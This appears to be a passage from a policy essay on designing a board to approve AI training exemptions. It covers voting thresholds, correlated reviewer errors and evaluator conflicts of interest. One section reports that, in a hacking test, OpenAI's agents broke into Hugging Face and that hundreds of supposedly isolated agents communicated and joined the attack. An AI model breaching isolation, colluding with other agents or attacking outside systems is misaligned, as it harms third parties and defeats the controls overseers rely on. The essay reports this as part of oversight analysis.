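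The group's decisions were secret at first too. The journal Science revealed that it had approved two bird flu projects, in the same Wisconsin and Netherlands laboratories whose experiments had started the controversy in 2011. HHS and NIH then publicised the projects but not the risk reviews, according to Science's *After criticism, federal officials to revisit policy for reviewing risky virus experiments*. Without the reviews, outsiders could not tell whether the group had approved the projects carefully. In February 2019 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Tom Inglesby argued in the Washington Post that the public had to know about such work, as Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Transparency needed around potentially dangerous experiments on deadly viruses* recounts.

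GAO recommended in 2023 that HHS define the standard for referrals and publish more about the group's members and methods. HHS had done neither by December 2025, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026).

### The replacement of 2024 to 2026

The federal government issued a broader policy in May 2024 that was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. The Congressional Research Service (2025) found it unclear whether the older rules still applied in the meantime. NIH suspended funding for the most dangerous work. The replacement arrived on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

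The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning experiments that make a pathogen more harmful in any of several listed ways and could have serious consequences for society. If a proposal might fall into that category, a new independent review body examines it before an agency can fund it. The changes answer most of the earlier complaints:

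| Complaint about the old group | Rule for the new body |
|---|---|
| Nobody knew who the members were | It must provide members' names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest |
| It saw only what agencies referred | It also receives researchers' statements that their work is not covered, and may audit up to 25% of them a year |
| It did not publish its reasoning | It must report publicly on its recommendations every year |
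| Reviews had no fixed pace | It should finish within 90 days, or 30 in urgent cases |

The power to audit applicants who declare themselves exempt is probably the best of these changes, and an AI board should copy it. Without audits, a developer could describe a large training run as several smaller ones and never apply. Some weaknesses remain. The policy doesn't require members' names to be public and doesn't cover research with purely private funding. The body still only makes recommendations, and its members can include government officials. To protect the body's independence, ASPR plans to run it through a federally funded research centre, but hasn't yet published the details.

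Some politicians want a stronger body. The U.S. *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), a bill that a Senate committee advanced in September 2025, would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board by law. Some microbiologists think the 2026 policy is already too strict. Their professional society, ASM, warned that shutting down several broadly defined kinds of research would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP News' *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The body is worth watching because it resembles an AI exemption board more closely than anything before it, but it has no record of decisions yet.

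### What carries over to AI training

The older committees worked slowly compared with the pace of AI. Governments submitted methyl bromide requests in 2003 for use in 2005, and the two paused bird flu projects waited more than four years for funding to resume. Even the new 90-day limit is long by AI standards, because at the pace METR found in OpenAI's figures, 90 days would bring as much progress as nearly two years did at the old rate. Since the run stays forbidden during the review, the main danger is that a smaller permitted model becomes good enough in that time to make the run unnecessary. The board should therefore repeat the necessity test just before it decides.

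An AI board would have to keep more secrets than the methyl bromide committee, whose requests mostly concerned crops, buildings and tonnages that the parties could publish. A training plan is more like a proposal for virus research, because it contains trade secrets and perhaps instructions for building a dangerous model. But the American experience shows that a board can keep the plan secret without hiding everything else. It could publish its members' qualifications, the number of requests it received and refused, and a summary of its reasons. If members face threats, it could give their names only to the governments in the treaty.

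The number of applicants would depend mainly on the compute ceiling. The smallpox committee deals with two laboratories, while the methyl bromide committee had dozens of requests in a single round. A company with 160 H100 chips, which cost about $5 million, could complete a run at the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in roughly ten weeks. Many companies could afford that, so a board might receive far more requests than a dozen experts can read. The board could let governments screen applicants first, as the Montreal Protocol does, but each government would then advocate for the requests it had chosen.

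Reviewers of AI training requests would have a numerical limit to apply, the FLOP ceiling, which reviewers of virus experiments lacked. That advantage disappears if the treaty exempts whole categories such as "medical technology", because someone must then decide what counts as medical. The American case shows that such decisions depend heavily on who makes them.

The cases differ most in whether a mistake can be undone. Excess methyl bromide damages the ozone layer, but the parties could correct an overly generous decision the following year. A virus that escapes may keep spreading whatever the reviewers decide next. A dangerous model falls between the two while its developer has the only copy, since the developer can still delete it. Once someone has stolen or published the weights, it is more like the escaped virus. Even deletion may not be final, because a team that knows how it trained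 a model can train it again, much as scientists can rebuild a virus from its published genetic sequence. According to a WHO report, the smallpox committee noted in 2021 that scientists in one country had done this with the COVID-19 virus before the country had a single case.

This makes two of the Montreal Protocol's shortcuts unsuitable for AI. One is interim approval while the experts finish their work. The other is the emergency rule in UNEP's *Decision IX/7*, which lets a country use up to 20 tonnes of methyl bromide after just notifying the secretariat, with the experts evaluating the use afterwards. Under either rule, a developer could have its model before the review was finished. An AI board could offer a faster review in an emergency, as the new American policy does, but training should not start until the board has decided. The board should also write "refused" in cases where the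 methyl bromide experts once wrote "noted".

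## How should the board vote and record disagreement?

Suppose seven specialists vote on whether the medical institute's safety case is good enough. Each has a 20% chance of approving an unsafe run and a 20% chance of refusing a safe one. Together, they could approve one in 30 unsafe runs or one in 78,000, depending on how many approvals the charter requires.

### Seven reviewers under four rules

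Under majority rule, a seven-member board approves an unsafe run when at least four reviewers are wrong. If each reviewer independently has a 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that exactly four are wrong is 35 × 0.2^4 × 0.8^3, or 2.9%, because there are 35 ways to pick four people out of seven. Adding the cases with five, six or seven mistakes brings the total to 3.3%. Under unanimity, the board approves an unsafe run only if all seven are wrong, and the chance of that is 0.2^7, or about one in 78,000. But a safe run then needs seven correct votes, which has a probability of 0.8^7, or 21%, so the board would refuse 79% of safe runs.

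Changing the voting rule can reduce wrong approvals about as much as replacing the members. Requiring five approvals instead of four cuts wrong approvals from 3.3% to 0.5%. Under majority rule, replacing all seven members with people who make half as many mistakes would cut them to 0.3%. But the five-vote rule also makes the board refuse more safe runs, whereas better members would refuse fewer.

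Now suppose that half the time all seven share a single judgement, because they had the same training or rely on the same sources. That judgement is wrong 20% of the time. The chance of a wrong approval under majority rule becomes

(0.5 × 0.2) + (0.5 × 0.033) = 11.7%.

Under unanimity it becomes 10%, nearly all of it from shared mistakes.

| Approvals needed | Unsafe runs approved: independent | Unsafe runs approved: half shared | Safe runs refused: independent | Safe runs refused: half shared |
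|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 3.3% | 11.7% | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.5% | 10.2% | 14.8% | 17.4% |
| 6 of 7 | 0.04% | 10.0% | 42.3% | 31.2% |
| 7 of 7 | 0.001% | 10.0% | 79.0% | 49.5% |

Diversity of background matters more than the number of seats. While members share half their judgements, neither a different voting rule nor more seats can get wrong approvals below 10%, because neither would correct the mistakes members share. If the seven members shared only a quarter of their judgements, wrong approvals under majority rule would fall to 7.5%. Even three fully independent reviewers would do slightly better than the original seven, with wrong approvals at 10.4%.

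### Condorcet's jury theorem

The belief that larger committees make better decisions has a mathematical basis in a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. In its modern form, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the theorem applies when a group chooses between two options, one of which is correct, and each member independently has the same chance, above one half, of being right. The chance that the majority is right then rises as the group grows (counting only odd sizes) and approaches certainty.

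Independence is the weakest of these assumptions. A secret ballot stops one vote from influencing another, but people who have read the same misleading document will still tend to make the same mistake. In a later version of the theorem that allows for this, a very large group does only as well as the available facts allow. In the half-shared example, that limit is 90%.

The assumption of equal ability is also doubtful for an exemption board. Adding less able members can make the majority less reliable. The theorem applies only to questions that have a correct answer, such as whether the institute's containment will hold. There may be no correct answer to whether a possible drug is worth the remaining risk.

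Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. If *J* experts' errors all have the same correlation ρ with one another, the equivalent number is

*J* / (1 + (*J* − 1)ρ).

In the half-shared example ρ is 0.5, so seven reviewers are worth 1.75 independent ones, and adding more would never make the board worth more than two. The formula is for numerical estimates, so it is only a rough guide to votes. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) describes work by Kaniovski showing that groups with the same correlations between pairs of voters can differ greatly in how often the majority is right.

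### Why experts make the same mistakes

Experts often share training, data and methods. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* lists some high correlations between experts' answers, including 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. These figures overstate the problem, because experts also agree when they are all correct. Their model suggests that experts agree mainly because the pieces of evidence they use are correlated. If all the evidence in the institute's safety case comes from one set of tests, an engineer and a biologist will tend to reach the same conclusion. The board therefore needs evidence from more than one source as well as a variety of members.

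A board could also make use of disagreement among AI experts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field 2025) surveyed 111 of them and found two clusters of belief. One group tended to see AI as a tool that people can control, and the other as a potentially uncontrollable agent. Asked whether people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, safety researchers averaged 1.29 on a five-point scale of agreement, and academics 2.93. Only about a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, and few of those who did were safety researchers, so the survey is weak evidence of how common each view is. But if a board were drawn entirely from either group, its members' judgments of the institute's shutdown plan would probably be too similar. There is good reason to include both groups, because Ladha (1992) showed that majorities can become more accurate when groups of voters tend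 to err in opposite directions.

Reviewers who use AI models to read safety cases may start to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models judge how pairs of sentences were related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models shared so many mistakes that their nine votes were worth about two independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with roughly 0.02% for independent voters of the same accuracy. Giving each reviewer a different company's model might not help much, because in each of the three pairs of models with the most similar errors, the two models came from different companies. Those models are now old, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. At least some board members should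 form their first opinion without AI help.

Deference to a respected colleague can have the same effect as shared training. *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) found that experts largely agree on which of their peers are best, but that this ranking is a poor guide to who performs well. A famous researcher on the board could therefore sway the others without being any more likely to be right. Adding members wouldn't necessarily dilute that influence. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, a study of experts in natural resource management, pooling the estimates of all 58 participants gave no better results than the average group of five to nine.

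### Vetoes and supermajorities

Unanimity gives every member a veto, like the vetoes held by OpenAI's senior leaders or by the two governments in the MIRI draft. It makes a corrupt approval difficult, because an applicant would have to win over the whole board. But it lets a single member loyal to a rival state block every request from the applicant's country. If approval takes five of seven votes, blocking a request takes three members.

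Unanimity may also change how people vote. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) models jurors who vote strategically. In the model, a unanimity rule can produce high rates of both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals. On the board, a reviewer with doubts about the institute's run would know that their vote matters only if the other six approve. If safe and unsafe runs are equally common and the six have judged independently, six approvals and one doubt make the odds 1,024 to 1 that the run is safe, so the reviewer would suppress the doubt and approve. But the other six may have reasoned the same way, in which case their approvals are much weaker evidence than they seem.

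*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) replied that unanimity does best once the model allows for mistrials and discussion among jurors. Experiments partly support both sides. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), many participants voted to convict against their own information under unanimity, but the groups' decisions did not match the theory's predictions. An exemption board would discuss its cases, so strategic voting is a weaker objection to unanimity than the number of safe training runs the rule would lead the board to refuse.

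The right threshold depends on how much worse a wrong approval is than a wrong refusal. If safe and unsafe requests are equally common, raising the requirement from four approvals to five causes four extra wrong refusals for each wrong approval it prevents. Raising it from five to six causes 64, and raising it from six to seven causes 1,024. These ratios stay the same even if the members sometimes share a judgement.

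Requiring five of seven members to approve looks like a sensible minimum for the safety vote, because a refused applicant can return with better evidence but nobody can recall a stolen model. Requiring six is defensible for a model that could help cause mass deaths. Unanimity is hard to justify, especially as it barely reduces wrong approvals when members rely on the same sources.

These calculations treat all seven reviewers as equally able to judge every question, but a specialist may be the only one who can see a particular flaw. If the security specialist knows that an attacker could break into the institute's network, six colleagues who can't follow the argument should not be able to outvote them. So each specialist could have a veto within their own field, which a second specialist in that field would have to confirm. If specialists are wrong 20% of the time and their mistakes are independent,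 requiring confirmation would cut the chance that at least one of the seven vetoes blocks a safe run from 79% to 25%. It would also reduce the chance of catching a flaw that only one field can see from 80% to 64%. A veto without confirmation may therefore be better for the most dangerous runs.

### Separate votes and split boards

Voting separately on safety and necessity prevents a valuable purpose from making up for a weak safety case, but it isn't always stricter than a single vote. Suppose five of seven members think a training run is safe, five think it is necessary, and only three think it is both. The run would pass both separate votes by five to two, but it would fail a single vote by four to three if every member insisted on both conditions.

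Separate votes also let the board set a high threshold for safety but require only a simple majority on necessity, a question that may have no correct answer for the votes to converge on. The applicant also learns which part of the request failed. The board should vote on safety first, preferably before anyone presents the medical benefits.

If a vote falls short of the threshold, the board should refuse the request. Members who abstain or can't assess the evidence should count as not having approved, and the required number of approvals should stay the same when someone is absent. Otherwise an applicant could benefit from submitting a case that few members understand. Refusing by default gives opponents of a request a reason to stall, so the charter also needs a deadline for the vote. If the board refuses because evidence is missing, it should specify the experiment or document it wants.

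### Assigning cases by lot

With enough qualified people, the board could draw a panel at random for each request. If it had three specialists in each of seven fields and drew one from each, there would be 2,187 possible panels. Developers and governments would not know in advance whom to lobby, and no official could steer a case to lenient reviewers. Random assignment also allows reviewers to be compared fairly. If one person approves far more requests than colleagues who receive similar cases, the difference is probably due to the reviewer.

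Random panels have two main drawbacks. Similar applicants may get different answers, so the permanent legal staff would have to compare each decision with earlier ones. And an applicant who could get a new panel after every refusal would eventually find a favourable one. When five approvals are required and judgements are half shared, a panel has a 10.2% chance of approving an unsafe request. Over five attempts, the chance of at least one approval rises to about 42% if the panels err independently. Resubmitted requests should therefore return to the original panel, with new evidence.

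Random assignment does not correct mistakes that the whole roster shares. If all 21 specialists learned their field at the same three developers, every panel would have the same blind spots.

### An appointed opponent

For each request, the board could appoint someone to argue for refusal. The institute will have prepared its case for months, while no board member has a particular duty to attack it. That person could write the dissenting report that the board needs in addition to the developer's own.

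An old precedent is the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which tried capital cases before at least 23 judges. Dewan, in *When Consensus Acquits*, cites the medieval jurist Maimonides, who held that a capital court must include judges willing to argue for the accused. The exemption board instead needs members willing to argue against the applicant, who already has plenty of advocates.

Board members may discount objections from a colleague appointed to object. This opponent would be more useful with a budget for independent tests, because new evidence would make the reviewers rely less on the developer's results. The opponent should report in writing before the discussion starts and should not vote, so that nobody has to argue one side and then judge the case impartially.

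### Voting at the same time

Each member should write down their own view, including their estimate of the probability that the run is unsafe, before hearing anyone else's. After discussing the case, members should all vote at the same time.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) made a similar change in 2007. Members of its advisory committees on drugs and medical devices used to vote one after another, explaining their votes as they went. Now they vote at the same time and give their reasons afterwards. Chan and Markou, in *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, studied 563 meetings from before and after the change. The share of unanimous votes fell from about 45% to 26%. Discussions covered more varied information, and speaking time became more equal. Chan and Markou think members had more reason to question one another before the vote because they could no longer learn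 from earlier votes.

The recommendations seem to have improved too. Of the drugs the committees recommended and the FDA approved, 8.6% were later withdrawn for safety or effectiveness reasons under the old system, compared with 3.4% under the new one. The committees recommended a slightly higher share of drugs than before, so they had not become stricter. But the comparison is based on only 11 withdrawals, the newer drugs had had less time to be withdrawn, and there was no control group because all the committees changed at about the same time.

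*Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior*, a study of an FDA panel on heart devices, found that members who spoke later were more likely to end up in the minority, even when everyone voted at once. So the board should draw the speaking order by lot.

The board should also leave enough time for questions. *Innovation Adoption by Committee* (Canen and Iaryczower, 2024) estimated how 15 FDA committees would perform under different arrangements. Shortening the discussion generally made recommendations much less accurate, whereas changing the members or the rule for ending discussion had mixed effects. The committees usually behaved as if everyone had to agree before questions could stop. An exemption board could adopt that practice up to its deadline, so that a lone doubter could prolong the questioning but not veto the result.

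### Why a dissent can be good news

The board should publish the vote count, because the margin affects how much confidence a decision deserves. For independent reviewers, *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the chance that the majority is right as 1/(1 + (*q*/*p*)^*d*), where *p* is each reviewer's chance of being right, *q* is the chance of being wrong, and *d* is the margin in votes. If each reviewer has a 20% error rate, a four-to-three majority is right 80% of the time, no more often than a single reviewer.

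Shared judgements make unanimous votes much less convincing. The next table assumes that half of all requests are safe.

| Votes for and against approval | Chance the run is safe: independent | Chance the run is safe: half shared |
|---|---|---|
| 7–0 | 99.99% | 83% |
| 6–1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 5–2 | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| 4–3 | 80% | 80% |

In the half-shared case, a vote of six to one is much better evidence of safety than a unanimous vote, because the dissent shows that the members were thinking independently. Real reviewers who share sources still disagree sometimes, so the true difference would be smaller. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) found a similar effect with eyewitnesses. In its model, if there is a 1% chance that the police ran an identity parade that pointed witnesses to the suspect, no number of unanimous witnesses can make guilt 95% certain.

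The Sanhedrin acquitted a defendant if all the judges voted to convict. According to Dewan, a ruler who controls a court will usually produce a unanimous verdict, so refusing to act on unanimous verdicts gives rulers less reason to control the court. An exemption board shouldn't automatically reject unanimous approvals, because some safety cases will deserve everyone's approval, and a government that controlled all seven members could order one to dissent. But after a unanimous approval, the board should check whether everyone relied on the same test or the same colleague, and if so, commission another test before training starts.

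Each member should give written reasons for their vote, including the evidence that persuaded them, how confident they are, and what would change their mind. The board should record confidence because in *TASTE* strong confidence after discussion was a sign that other researchers would agree. Members should sign their reasons in the confidential record, even if the published summary leaves out their names. Governments will quote dissents in their disputes, and some members may write for that audience, but recording only the approval would hide the doubts that inspectors most need to know about. For example, if a dissenter expects the institute's monitoring to miss a particular kind of misbehaviour, inspectors can plant an instance of it in the first week of training and see whether anyone notices.

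## Which conflicts of interest matter, and which rules work?

If approval takes five votes out of seven, one biased reviewer can do limited damage to the review of the medical institute's request. Several reviewers who would gain from the same wrong answer can do much more, for example if three of them own shares in the cloud company that rents the institute its chips. They need not be dishonest, because people tend to check a conclusion less carefully, without noticing, when they want it to be true.

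### Ten ties that could bias a reviewer

| Tie | Likely effect | Can the reviewer end it? |
|---|---|---|
| Salary from a developer | Favours that developer | Yes, by resigning, though loyalties may last |
| Shares or options | Favours that developer | Yes, if someone will buy them |
| Recent consulting | Favours the former client | Only time weakens it |
| Pending job offer | Favours the future employer | Yes, by declining |
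| A spouse's or relative's holdings | As for the reviewer's own | Not alone |
| A funder with stakes in developers | Discourages findings that hurt the industry | Only if the reviewer's employer finds other money |
| Tie to a competitor | Usually favours refusal | As for the same tie to the applicant |
| Dependence on future access | Softens criticism | Only if someone else controls access |
| Public commitment for or against AI development | Either way | No |
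| A state's stake in its own developers | Favours them and disfavours their rivals | No |

Reviewers should end any ties that create a conflict of interest, where they can, before joining the board. They can't shed a nationality or a long-held opinion in the same way, so the board has to limit the effect of these by choosing who votes on which case.

Ties to competitors matter more under a moratorium than in an ordinary market. An exemption lets one developer do training that is illegal for its rivals, so a reviewer with shares in a rival would gain from a refusal. If the rival is planning a similar request, the same reviewer might prefer an approval because it would set a precedent.

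The rule for strong opinions about AI should be less strict, because excluding everyone who has one would leave the board with people who have barely thought about the subject. But a reviewer who has publicly campaigned for or against the institute's request should withdraw from that case.

Governments can gain from refusals as well as approvals. If a member's vote doesn't count when the applicant comes from their own country, it probably shouldn't count when the applicant comes from that country's main rival either. With three specialists in each field, the board could usually find a substitute.

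### Do ties change votes?

The best evidence comes from the FDA's drug advisory committees. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at Food and Drug Administration Drug Advisory Committee Meetings* (Lurie et al., 2006) examined 221 meetings from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of the meetings, at least one member or voting consultant disclosed a conflict, yet only 1% of members had to withdraw. The study found a weak relationship between some kinds of conflict and votes, but leaving out everyone with a conflict would not have changed the result of any meeting studied.

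*Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) used a larger dataset of 15,739 votes by 1,379 people at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. It compared the odds of a vote for the company seeking approval (the chance of a favourable vote divided by the chance of an unfavourable one).

- Members whose only financial ties were to that company had 1.49 times the odds of members with no ties.
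- Members who sat on an advisory board for that company alone had 4.97 times the odds.
- Members with ties to both the company and its competitors had 1.16 times the odds, a difference that could easily be chance.

The two studies are compatible because a tie can influence a member's vote without changing the outcome, since many committee votes are not close. Neither study proves that the ties caused the votes. For example, a cardiologist may join a company's advisory board because they already admire its drug. But the FDA had kept some people with serious conflicts from voting, so the figures may understate how closely ties and votes would be linked on an unscreened committee.

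A later review, *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports, opinion pieces, and narrative reviews* (Nejstgaard et al., 2020), pooled four studies covering 629 committee reports. Favourable recommendations were 1.2 times as likely where there were conflicts, but the size of the effect is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval (0.99 to 1.45) just includes no effect.

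Pham-Kanter's figures give a rough idea of what such ties could do to an exemption board. Suppose each reviewer without ties has a 20% chance of approving an unsafe run, and a tie changes the odds of that mistake as it changed the odds of a favourable vote. An ordinary tie to the applicant alone would raise the 20% to 27%, and a seat on the applicant's advisory board would raise it to 55%. If approval takes five of seven votes and reviewers err independently, the results are:

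| Ties on the board | Unsafe runs approved |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5% |
| One reviewer with an ordinary tie | 0.6% |
| One reviewer from the applicant's advisory board | 1.0% |
| All seven with ordinary ties | 1.9% |
| Three reviewers from the applicant's advisory board | 4.2% |

One conflicted reviewer has a fairly small effect under the voting rule, but three with strong ties make a wrong approval about nine times as likely. The calculation leaves out anything a conflicted member might do in discussion, such as steering colleagues away from an awkward question.

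Ties in AI could easily be stronger than those in medicine. Drug specialists often work with several companies, and Pham-Kanter found no clear bias among members with ties to competing companies. But there are only a few frontier AI developers, and an engineer may have worked for just one. An early employee's shares in a leading AI developer can also be worth millions, whereas 30% of the disclosed investments in Lurie and colleagues' sample exceeded $25,000.

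### What AI evaluators ask of themselves

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has gone further than most in writing rules for people who assess AI developers. In September 2026 it published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter with more than 100 signatories. The letter asks that no frontier AI company own, govern or have other significant commercial business with an evaluation organisation that works inside it. Evaluators should not accept any payment or reward that depends on their findings, but a fixed fee would be acceptable.

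The letter also asks companies to use several evaluation organisations and let them speak directly to the company's board. Evaluators need protection from retaliation, including funding they can count on after an unflattering report. These conditions are sensible, though some signatories lead or work for organisations that companies might choose as evaluators, so they have an interest in how the practice develops.

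The letter's rules mainly concern organisations. On individuals, it asks evaluators to "disclose and mitigate potential conflicts of interest" and cites AEF-1, the Forum's 19-page standard, as an example of more detailed terms. METR, one of the evaluators that report against AEF-1, says it contributed to the standard.

Bak-Coleman (2026), a critic of the AEF-1 standard, argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that it forbids less than its length suggests. Clause 2.2 requires that the developer under evaluation "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Clause 2.4 relies on disclosure of stakes that the developer or a competitor holds in the evaluator, and the checklist includes a question about whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor.

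The word "simultaneously" leaves out past jobs, recent consulting and pending offers. The scientific journal PNAS, by comparison, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Bak-Coleman gives three examples:

- An evaluator on METR's assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic. The checklist answer on simultaneous employment was still "No".
- A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI, and whom OpenAI lists as a contributor to its safety document for GPT-4o, later co-wrote a report by the evaluation group Transluce that assessed GPT-4o.
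- A former OpenAI employee joined METR and worked on a report that evaluated OpenAI. The recent job does not appear in the report's AEF-1 checklist.

These examples show gaps in the standard, but they don't show that anyone's findings were wrong. A former employee might be harsher than a stranger. In the Anthropic case, Bak-Coleman got the information from METR's own disclosures, so METR evidently told readers more than the checklist required. Disclosure still seems inadequate for that tie, because readers cannot tell how much the prospect of a job affected the assessment. An evaluator can instead pause job talks or leave the project.

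Another criticism is that AEF-1 doesn't expressly stop a competitor from controlling an evaluator. In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, as an embedded assessor. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar Goodfire from serving as assessor. Bak-Coleman grants that nothing public shows whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology are stricter with the panels that write their guidelines. A panel member with ties to a competing product's maker may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations affected.

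Bak-Coleman also describes a hypothetical evaluator whose sister holds shares in the company under assessment, whose father's charity funds the work, and who hopes to be invited back. None of the specific questions on the AEF-1 checklist would reveal these conflicts. The general duty to disclose potential conflicts might, but people are more likely to forget a tie that nobody asks about.

The Forum, METR, Transluce and Goodfire do not seem to have replied publicly as of 5 December, two days after the essay appeared. People involved in the Forum's work had contacted Bak-Coleman about an earlier essay and pointed to AEF-1, prompting the detailed criticism.

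METR has its own, broader test, quoted in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026). Staff write down every potential conflict in full, then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read the list would have "materially less trust in the assessment". This could catch all ten ties in the table above, including ones that nobody thought to put on a checklist. Its weakness is that METR judges its own conflicts. An exemption board could use the same test but give the decision to an ethics officer who answers to neither the board nor the applicant.

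### The dispute over METR's personal ties

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a hacking test. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former official who then joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. It also reports that an Anthropic employee had recently moved to METR.

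METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. The public dates are consistent with that timing, since the investigators' last visit ended on 16 August, METR published its report on 26 August, and Axios covered the appointment on 9 September. But METR didn't say when Christiano and OpenAI began discussing the seat. A good rule would cover a spouse's pending appointments as well as current ones, because the prospect of a post can influence someone before the appointment is official.

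Nothing suggests that the marriage influenced the findings, which were unflattering to OpenAI. The report described about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents that communicated with one another, about 700 of which joined the attack. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the leading developers are well suited to evaluating models. Both points are true and explain why such ties are common, but they don't show that the ties are harmless.

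Some of METR's critics are more concerned about its staff's links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much of the work on AI risk. They object mainly to the staff's beliefs. Bak-Coleman, who dismisses claims that AI is about to destroy humanity as "crank", objects to the movement for nearly the opposite reason, that its donors and staff are too close to the industry. Excluding everyone either group of critics objects to would leave a board with few AI safety researchers.

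### Access and indirect funding

An evaluator that refuses a developer's money can still depend on the developer's goodwill. METR does not accept funding from AI companies or donations from frontier companies' employees, but it accepts free use of the companies' models. It used roughly $400,000 of free credits on the Hugging Face investigation, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

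METR was unusually frank about the pressure this creates. It explains in a footnote that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that the investigators knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. These concerns affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. METR also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in places after feedback from OpenAI, though it stands by its substantive conclusions. If this happens at an evaluator that takes care over its independence, it probably happens at others that don't mention it.

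Developers can also limit what evaluators publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that the report had been redacted.

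An exemption board would be much less exposed to this pressure than METR, which needs an invitation from the developer. The developer would need the board's permission to train, so if it withheld documents or complained about a reviewer's tone, its run would stay forbidden. The board would lose this advantage if it relied on reports from evaluators who need developers to invite them back.

Donors can create a more distant tie between evaluators and AI companies. Bak-Coleman describes how billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support evaluators, while staff move between all three. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder that has supported Redwood Research, holds investments in AI (Against Malaria Foundation, *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments*, 2026). According to The Next Web, AI wealth throughout philanthropy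 comes from the same few companies, whether as founders' shares, employees' shares or corporate grants.

Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators belonged to a group called "Cleaner Futures". The comparison explains why the public might be suspicious, but it is weaker as evidence of bias, because donors who fund research on AI's dangers may well want to hear about them, even if their investments lose some value. Still, an unfavorable safety report could in principle reduce both a donor's wealth and the evaluator's next grant.

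A treaty could fund the board from states' contributions instead of private donations. Some of those states would have large stakes in their own developers, so the budget should be fixed for several years, and no state should be able to withhold its share because of one of the board's decisions.

### What each rule catches and misses

| Rule | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Ties that colleagues or outsiders can then challenge | The bias itself, and anything the form doesn't ask about |
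| Recusal | A tie to one applicant or its direct rival | Interests in the whole industry |
| Waiver, which lets a conflicted expert take part | Nothing; it keeps expertise that the board can't find elsewhere | The bias, if whoever grants the waiver badly needs the expert |
| Ban | Clear ties such as salary and shares | Friendships, beliefs and ties the drafters didn't foresee |
| Cooling-off period | Recent jobs, and rewards soon after service | Shares the person has kept, and promises for later |
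| Blind trust, in which a manager controls the investments | Bias towards investments the manager buys later | Original shares, which the reviewer knows about until the manager sells them |

Disclosure is the least demanding of these rules and can even backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had volunteers estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had a better view. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were too high. They exaggerated more when they had to disclose this, and the volunteers did not discount the advice enough to offset the exaggeration. Estimating the value of coins is very different from reviewing a safety case, but a board should not assume that declaring an interest makes it harmless.

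Recusal works well if it covers the whole case. A reviewer who leaves only for the vote has already had hours to influence colleagues. The cardiologists' compromise, in which a conflicted member may speak but not vote, keeps both the member's useful knowledge and their bias in the discussion. An exemption board could instead let conflicted specialists answer written questions, with their ties stated at the top of each answer. Waivers would be better used to allow this than to let such people vote. Pressure to grant waivers tends to grow when experts are scarce. The US Congress limited waivers for FDA committees in 2007 and dropped the limit in 2012.

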